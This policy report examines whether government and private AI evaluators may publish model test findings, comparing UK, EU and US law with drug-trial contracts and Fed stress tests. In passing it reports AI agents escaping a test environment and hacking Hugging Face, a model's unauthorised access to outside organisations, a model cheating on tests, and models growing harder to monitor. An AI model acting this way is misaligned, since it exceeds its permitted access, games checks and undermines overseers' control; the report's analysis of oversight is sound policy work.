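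The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, made a fuller case in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised the institute's work but pointed out that it rests on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to halt a release. It argued that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

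Others want a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called in September for an AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the institute itself an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised to put it on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute is more cautious. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it sees merit in leaving most AI to existing regulators, but thinks the most capable models may need a more central and active approach.

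The business committee's list of ten gaps does not include the institute's lack of a right to publish. The omission matters because a law on access could let the institute demand any model and still leave a minister free to withhold the results. A regulator with its own statute might be better protected, since ministers would find it harder to move or instruct, but only if the statute covered publication. Britain has a different arrangement for the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament.

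### The case for voluntary access

The government replies that expertise should come first. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness argued that the state needed to build its own capability, above all through the institute, and that static rules might suit such a fast-changing technology badly. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) draws a comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. The point is fair, and the institute's hundred or more technical experts are hard to replace. But the inspectors had an Act of Parliament behind them as well as expertise, so the example supports the case for a statute almost as well.

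A more specific argument is that voluntary testing can go deeper than compulsory testing. A cooperative developer can do more than hand over the model, for example by lending engineers who know how to get the best performance out of it. Parliament could list such help in a statute, but the list would date quickly, and a reluctant company could comply while delivering the model on the last permitted day and answering only the questions it had to. The results could then be misleading, because a badly run test tends to make a model look less capable than it is. Developers might also become more guarded if anything they told the institute could later support a fine or a ban.

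The institute's record gives this argument some support. It got early access to Mythos Preview and has run closed American models with their safeguards off. The access it missed in 2024 is evidence against the argument, and Britain has never tried compulsory testing, so there is no domestic record to compare. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, although some would no doubt offer only the minimum.

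Jurisdiction is a harder problem for supporters of compulsory testing. The business committee acknowledged that most developers of the strongest models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling there, but a company might respond by launching in Britain late or not at all. Britain's threat to keep a product off its market is probably weaker than the same threat from the United States or the European Union, because Britain is only a medium-sized market.

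These objections apply mainly to compulsory access. A narrower law could keep testing voluntary and protect the institute's right to publish findings from any test it runs, after a fixed comment period and with limited redactions. Developers could still refuse testing, but they would have to explain to customers and ministers why a competitor had agreed to a public test and they had not. It is uncertain how much that would worry them, but this law would be less risky than compulsion. It would bind ministers as well only if it imposed a duty to publish.

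### British legislation at the end of 2026

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. By October 2026 it had introduced no such law, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, but this power is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by then. It seems poorly suited to a rule on publishing the results of hacking tests.

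Pressure grew after several incidents that summer, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Later that month Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules amid safety* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before a model's release. In October Narayan said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but he did not announce a bill.

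Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government answered the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, during Britain's presidency, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already before Parliament could carry some extra requirements, though Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI. There is no timetable for a dedicated AI bill.

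Under the principles Burnham proposed, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, would check whether developers were managing those risks. Burnham did not say whether the experts could publish what they found. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute is due to publish more detailed technical proposals, where it could raise the question.

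## The EU AI Act: compulsory evaluation and confidentiality

Unlike the British and American evaluators, the European Commission can require a developer to open a model to testing and can fine it for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the base for other products. A developer that must give access can no longer make secrecy a condition of access. But the power to compel access does not by itself create a right to publish the results, and the Act contains far more about keeping information confidential than about releasing it.

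The AI Office, which carries out the evaluations, is part of the European Commission and not an independent agency. Under the Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The politicians who lead the Commission are therefore ultimately responsible for what the office publishes.

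### From information request to evaluation

The Commission will usually start by requesting information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to check that the developer is complying. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue".

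Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information already gathered is not enough. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models that could affect the whole Union. An evaluation on the second ground does not require a prior information request and may follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

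So the office needs a reason to test, and the Act does not provide for routine evaluation of every major new model. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could argue about how that applies to a finished model a week before launch, but the office's power is clearest once the model is on the EU market. Its findings may therefore come too late to affect a release. UK AISI can sometimes test earlier because developers give it access voluntarily.

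### Access and outside experts

Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface, which lets software use a model, and access to source code. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final rules on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

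Under these rules the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask to use the computers that host the model, and to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The developer must make sure that technical limits do not seriously hamper the evaluation.

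The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This helps keep the test questions secret from the developer and makes it harder for the developer to guess the findings and prepare a public reply before the evaluators have finished.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, because private evaluators often work under contract to AI companies. The developer may object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but the Commission chooses the experts and need not dismiss one unless it agrees.

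The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so the Commission cannot get around the restrictions on publication by hiring a university team and letting it publish a paper. An expert who thinks the Commission is withholding a serious finding has no separate right under these rules to release it.

### Fines and corrective measures

Under Article 101, a developer that fails to give access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that supplies misleading information or ignores a corrective measure.

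Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The developer can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The 21-day window works much like a comment period, but it applies only to findings in a case that may end in a fine. The procedural rules set no such period for comments on an evaluation report.

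Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Customers would notice a withdrawal but might not learn what the evaluators found.

A case can also end with commitments that the developer offers during its talks with the AI Office. The Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This might be the fastest way to fix a dangerous model. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish the commitments or the findings behind them, so a developer that fears bad publicity also has a strong reason to settle early.

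### What the confidentiality rule protects

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information obtained in their work. They must protect trade secrets and source code, except in cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

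Only the first of these mainly protects the developer. The rest protect public authorities, and the Commission could use them to withhold a finding that the developer was happy to release. For instance, it could refuse to discuss the results of an open investigation on the ground that doing so might harm it.

The rule protects only confidential information, and not everything that evaluators learn is confidential. If the AI Office found that a model on sale to the public would explain how to attack a hospital's network, any customer could discover the same thing by asking the model, so the developer would struggle to call that a trade secret. The developer would have a better case for details of how it trained the model, or for results that depended on access to the weights.

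Article 78 also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. This is the most useful passage for an evaluator with an alarming result, but it creates no new powers and does not clearly cover unremarkable or reassuring results. If authorities published only the alarming results, the public would get a poor picture of how models compare.

The article also requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. If this rule covers test transcripts, outsiders who later doubt a published summary might find that the evidence behind it has been deleted. It is unclear whether the rule covers them, because the evaluators would have produced the transcripts themselves rather than collected them.

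### What the Commission could publish

The Commission would find it difficult to publish a full evaluation report. The report would probably draw on the developer's internal documents and describe weaknesses in enough detail to help an attacker, so the Commission would have to remove long passages.

Publishing a summary of the tests, the main scores and the conclusion is more realistic. Article 78 does not clearly prevent officials from doing this, though Article 92 does not require it. Because the Act does not explicitly grant a power to publish evaluation findings, a developer could threaten to sue over almost any summary, and cautious officials might decide not to publish one.

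The Commission might instead publish a formal decision, such as one imposing a fine. The procedural rules contain a fairly detailed method for settling disputes about secrets in these cases. The Commission can make a company justify each confidentiality claim, supply a version with the secret parts removed, and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

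The Commission can also overrule the company. If it decides that the material is not secret, or that there is an "overriding interest in its disclosure", it must tell the company, which has one week to object. The Commission may then issue a reasoned decision setting a release date at least a week away. A dispute could end within weeks, unless the company went to court.

This method would suit evaluation reports well, but it covers only information obtained for cases that may lead to a fine, so it does not apply if an evaluation ends without such a case. Much of it concerns what the accused company may see in the Commission's files, where "disclosure" does not necessarily mean disclosure to the public. However, the rules let the Commission ask companies to mark secrets in the Commission's decisions, which suggests that it expects to release versions of some decisions.

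### No duty to publish findings about models

Articles 88 to 94, which cover the supervision of general-purpose models, do not require anyone to publish an evaluation, a summary or even the fact that an evaluation took place. Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate", but does not require it to tell the public. The Commission could therefore test a model, find a serious fault and not tell the public, without breaching any of these articles.

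In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed many provisions and postponed some of them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that they left Articles 78, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged. They also did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

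The same amending law did create a publication duty for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. The AI Office supervises a system if, for example, one company makes both the system and its model. A new Article 75d requires the office to publish its decision when it finds that such a system breaks the rules or when it makes a company's commitments binding. The office must name the parties and give the decision's main content and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information. The duty also appears to cover decisions to close a case for lack of grounds.

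The AI Office must publish binding commitments it accepts about a company's chatbot but, rather oddly, need not publish those it accepts about the model that runs the chatbot. The difference may be justified, since findings about a model's dangerous abilities are more likely to help attackers. But Article 75d already takes account of confidential information, and a similar clause for models could add an exception for security. Even Article 75d covers only decisions, so it does not oblige the office to release the test results behind them.

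### Audit reports under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm, and Article 42 requires it to publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it. Neither the company nor a government can lawfully withhold the whole report just because it is embarrassing.

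However, the company can remove passages from the public version if it thinks they might reveal confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete report to the regulators and explain the removals. The regulators can then check what was removed, but the public sees the company's version first. A platform could publish the auditor's verdict without the figures readers need to judge it.

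| | General-purpose AI model | AI system under the AI Office | Very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines it | AI Office or experts it appoints | AI Office | Audit firm paid by the platform |
| What the law requires to be public | Nothing about the findings | Main content of certain decisions | Audit report |
| Who makes the first cut | Commission, if it publishes | AI Office | Platform |

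The Digital Services Act requires some version of a report to be published but lets the company it covers edit it, whereas under the AI Act a public body would do the editing but may decide not to publish at all. The laws also overlap. When a company builds an AI system into a very large platform, the recitals of the 2026 amendments make the platform's own risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing that system. The public may therefore learn more about a chatbot inside a social network than about the same model sold separately.

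### Use of the powers since August 2026

The AI Office began with information requests. It sent the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that requests had gone to more than thirty companies. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

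Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, have them withdrawn or recalled (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) links the requests to two incidents that summer, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission evidently felt able to name the companies and the subjects of its questions,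 but it has not published the answers.

The incidents also raised doubts about the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The developers could make the obvious argument that the exclusion for testing before release applies. But that exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers has had effects well outside the laboratory.

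By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026, there was still no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation, though one could be under way, since the Commission need not announce it. Campaigners evidently thought that the office had so far only asked questions. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their own test results. According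 to Uuk's summary, the letter does not ask for the Commission's findings to be published.

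## Publication clauses in access contracts: drug trials and private AI evaluators

No American, British or EU law requires a government evaluator to publish its findings about an AI model, so publication depends a good deal on the written agreement between the evaluator and the developer. Medical researchers have much longer experience with such agreements. Drug companies pay universities to test their products under contracts that usually cover publication. In the 1990s, one sentence in such a contract helped delay publication of a thyroid drug study for years.

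### The Synthroid contract

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. It dominated a market worth about $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that rival products were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three other preparations. Dong had recently published a letter favouring the brand-name products, and both sides expected Synthroid to perform best, according to *Thyroid Storm*, Rennie's 1997 editorial in the medical journal JAMA.

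The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 stated that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university's rules forbade such a clause. They gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, and 60 more if someone planned to file a patent application. But until 1993 the university had no general requirement that a central office check such contracts, and Dong thought the clause was routine wording.

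By the end of 1990, Dong had found that the four preparations were bioequivalent, meaning that patients' bodies absorbed them to about the same extent and at about the same speed. She sent the data to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study, with scores of complaints about its patients, tests and statistics. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Dong's team made numerous changes to the paper to satisfy the company, then decided to publish anyway.

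JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it on 13 January. One university lawyer had told her that the consent clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer advised that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was then trying to sell its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion, and the university feared a claim for large damages.

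The clause restricted discussion of the study as well as publication. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask the company to release the paper, the senior author stayed away, partly because the contract barred him from discussing the study. The association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the company, narrowly voted against asking. Meanwhile, company employees published their own reanalysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the original researchers.

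Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now owned Synthroid, dropped its objection to publication in November 1996, only after outsiders intervened. The Wall Street Journal had reported the story that April, and in November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Knoll of making misleading claims for the drug while holding undisclosed results that contradicted them. JAMA published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged. Dong's team estimated that switching to the other products could save $356 million a year. That August, Knoll agreed to pay $135 million to settle more than 60 class actions over the suppressed research, as Grace (1997) reported in *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users*.

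Some of the company's scientific objections had substance. Medical societies still criticise the FDA's bioequivalence test, and the American Thyroid Association advises patients against switching between products, according to *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer*. But Knoll could have raised its objections in a reply to a published paper, as it eventually did.

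The consent clause explains only part of the delay. For the first four years, Boots held up the paper by raising objections, which Dong kept answering because the company had no deadline to finish. The veto blocked publication only for the last two years or so, and nobody challenged it in court. Rennie argued that the university could have asked a judge whether the clause was reasonable, and doubted that the company would have risked the publicity of a lawsuit. The researchers had good reason to be more cautious, since they would have faced such a suit without the university's help.

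### What medical schools accept

Other research contracts had restrictions similar to those in Dong's. Rennie cites a 1994 study of research centres run jointly by universities and industry, in which 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a paper and 53% let it delay publication. The Thyroid Association responded to the affair by urging drug companies to drop restrictive clauses and warning its members not to sign them. In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals said they would refuse papers from trials in which the sponsor could withhold publication or had sole control of the data.

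Contracts did not change immediately. Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 institutions about agreements made between November 2001 and January 2002, according to Relias Media's *Duke: Industry-sponsored studies may be trouble*. They found that at the median institution, only 1% of agreements required authors of reports on multicentre trials to have access to all the trial data, Duke Health reported. Authors who are free to publish but see only part of the data may be unable to tell whether their paper is right.

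A fuller picture came from Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. They sent a questionnaire to the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at 122 American medical schools, and 107 took part. By then the outright veto had become hard to obtain: 93% said that they would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. More than 85% would also refuse to let the sponsor revise the paper. They disagreed much more about subtler forms of control:

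| Contract term | Would allow | Would refuse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor writes the draft | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor adds its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Sponsor bars researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A sponsor that writes the first draft has little need to ask for softer wording later. The figures may also make the schools look better than they were, because administrators said what they would accept, and nobody compared their answers with signed contracts. Even after signing, 17% of the schools had been in disputes with companies over access to data.

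Later reforms relied less on contracts. In 2005 journals and drug companies agreed that companies would register most trials in public databases before starting them, which lets readers compare the plan with the published analysis (Psychiatric News, *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, 2005). A 2007 federal law then required sponsors of many trials to post results, normally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law probably made public many results that contracts would not have, but the FDA had not used its power to fine sponsors that failed to comply, and more than a third of the trials remained unreported.

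### What private AI evaluators disclose

Private AI evaluators often work under terms that most of the administrators in the 2005 survey would have refused. Of these evaluators, METR has disclosed the most about its terms. It is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses their models free of charge. Its donors include UK AISI, and it has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Like UK AISI, it still depends on developers for early access to their models.

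METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had supplied a version with safeguards removed and let METR read the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR also reported catching the model cheating on tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way, so OpenAI's approval did not depend on a flattering report.

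The written terms were much harsher than the informal understanding. METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Special access is meant to provide such information, so this right could cover the most valuable findings. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried the same notice.

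METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. None of the four had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could redact non-public information about itself, and could silently leave the project any time before approving such information for release. Readers therefore would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left.

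METR was unusually candid about holding back. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR listed these omissions among the effects of needing the companies' goodwill, though a careful editor might cut such claims about anyone.

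OpenAI had more control over the investigation that followed its agents' hack of Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

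The investigators also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing from OpenAI. Some of these edits may have been improvements, and METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them softened the report without seeing the earlier draft. Publishing a list of the requested changes would let them tell, while revealing little of what the developer wants to keep secret.

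METR already does something similar for redactions. Each of its two larger reports opens by stating that, except where noted, the developers removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. When readers asked about METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed the cuts, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also marks each evaluation on its website as a partnership or as done without company involvement. Government evaluators could adopt all these practices without a new law.

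An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that does not. In 1997, Rennie described the same fear among universities and wanted their national associations to set common standards for contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, is attempting something similar with its first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The standard is voluntary, so it will work only if developers cannot easily find a competent evaluator outside the group. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited auditors to developers, so that developers no longer choose their own.

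### The OpenAI dismissals

A contract between a developer and an evaluator may not protect the developer's employees who help the evaluator. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

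OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the hack. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

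Korbak reported being told orally that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had objected to Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and had failed to remove when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or cutting its access.

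Neither side has published documents that would settle whether Korbak passed on something the policy plainly forbade or OpenAI used a vague policy against somebody who was too helpful. Outsiders do not know what employees were allowed to tell METR. An access agreement could name the developer's contacts, list what they may share, and bar the developer from punishing them for sharing it. Without such a term, employees at any company may reasonably decide to answer an evaluator's questions as narrowly as possible.

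### What a federal laboratory may promise

American government evaluators can work with companies under an existing type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory such as NIST can contribute staff, equipment and other resources to a company's research, but not money. The company can contribute the same kinds of resources and money. The US centre's agreements are secret, so it is not known whether any of them is of this type.

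The statute treats the company's information and the laboratory's results differently. If the company gives the laboratory trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential, the laboratory must not disclose them, even if the contract does not say so. For an AI evaluation, this rule might cover the model's weights, details of its training and the developer's unpublished tests.

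The laboratory may choose to protect information produced by the joint research for up to five years, but only if that information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had it come from the company. The protection can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, and a five-year term would outlast the commercial life of almost any AI model.

A developer would naturally ask for that protection, and could argue that a bad score on an unreleased model is commercial information. But under the statute the laboratory "may" protect the result, so it can decline. It would need to do so before signing, because it could hardly publish soon after promising five years of secrecy. The head of the parent agency can also reserve 30 days to reject an agreement or require changes, so the Commerce Department could strengthen or remove a publication clause in a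 NIST agreement.

### The parts of a publication clause

A clause that preserved publication would reverse the default in Dong's contract, under which the researcher could do nothing until the company agreed. It might read like this:

> The evaluator will send the developer a draft. Within 21 days the developer may point out factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove passages that would reveal a trade secret or a working method of attack. The developer may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable or because it rests on confidential evidence. If the developer does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish. These terms continue to apply to all tests begun before either party ends this agreement.

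The review period needs a fixed end, or a developer can keep objecting, as Boots did. The University of California's 30-day period would suit most reports on released models. A pre-deployment evaluation might need a much shorter one, since a month could delay the report until after the launch. If the developer needs longer to repair a dangerous weakness, the clause can allow one extension of a stated length, only for the passage describing that weakness.

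The grounds for redaction should be a closed list. "Non-public information", the phrase in METR's terms, is too broad because it covers every unpublished finding. This is why the sample includes the sentence about confidential evidence. Developers would fairly object that an evaluator might misjudge what counts as a trade secret, and that nobody can undo a disclosure. A neutral referee could rule on disputed passages within a few days while the evaluator published the rest.

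The sample clause treats a company's silence as consent, so a company cannot block a paper by leaving a letter unanswered, as Boots could under Dong's contract. To object, Boots would have had to name a passage and give a reason, and later readers could have judged both.

The duty of confidentiality normally continues after a contract ends. If the right to publish does not, a developer that expects an unfavorable draft can cancel the agreement to prevent the evaluator from publishing. The silent exit in METR's pilot was designed to have much the same effect. An evaluator that has to offer such an exit could still ask for the right to announce that a developer had withdrawn and at what stage.

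Dong's university had good rules but did not check her contract against them, so good wording alone would not have been enough. A government evaluator needs someone to review each agreement before it is signed, and a commitment from its department to defend it if the developer sues. Even then, the publication clause restrains only the developer, and the evaluator's own minister or agency head can still stop the report.

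## The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests: a statutory duty to publish

A statute can require an agency's leaders to publish. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to test large banks and publish a summary of the results. The Fed has also had to decide how much weight to give banks' objections to their results, and how much to tell banks about the test in advance.

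### What a stress test measures

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imaginary recession and whether it could keep lending afterwards. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The test covered 32 banks.

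The result depends on the bank's capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes. For example, a hypothetical bank has $9 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets. In the scenario, it loses $8 billion on those assets and earns $2 billion from its other business, which leaves $3 billion of capital, or 3% of its risk-adjusted assets. If the target is 4%, the bank is $1 billion short.

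A poor stress test result can increase the capital a bank must hold. Banking Dive explains that a bank with at least $100 billion in assets must hold capital of 4.5%, plus a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5% that depends partly on the test. The biggest global banks must hold still more. A bank cannot pay this capital out to shareholders, so it has a strong reason to dispute the Fed's figures.

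### The duty and the deadline

Section 165(i)(1) of the Act, 12 U.S.C. 5365(i)(1), requires the Federal Reserve to test each covered company every year and publish a summary of the results, as the Fed's *Supervisory and Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Covered Companies* (2012) explains. The Fed's own rule adds a deadline. Under *Review of the Board's analysis; publication of summary results* (eCFR), the Fed "will publicly disclose a summary" of its analysis of a company by 30 June of the test year.

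The statute sensibly imposes the duty to publish and leaves the date to the Fed's rule. The Fed could move the date by changing that rule, but only Congress could remove the duty. Because the deadline is public, people would know if the Fed missed it.

In the summaries, the Fed publishes each bank's projected revenue, losses on several kinds of loan, losses on trading and securities, and starting, lowest and final capital ratios. The Act also requires large banks to run the Fed's scenario themselves and publish their own results, so readers can compare a bank's estimate with the government's.

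Regulators typically keep bank examination results strictly confidential, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009), and the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from release. One reason is fear of a bank run, in which depositors hear of a problem, withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have survived. Congress made an exception for the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests. It could likewise require publication of certain named AI tests without opening all of an evaluator's files.

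### The 2009 test of 19 banks

The Fed first published stress test results for individual banks in May 2009, although no law required it to. Regulators had begun testing the 19 largest American banking groups that February, as confidence in the banks was collapsing. Those groups held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and more than 150 examiners took part in the tests. The regulators published their method on 24 April, gave each bank its preliminary results in late April, and released the final figures on 7 May.

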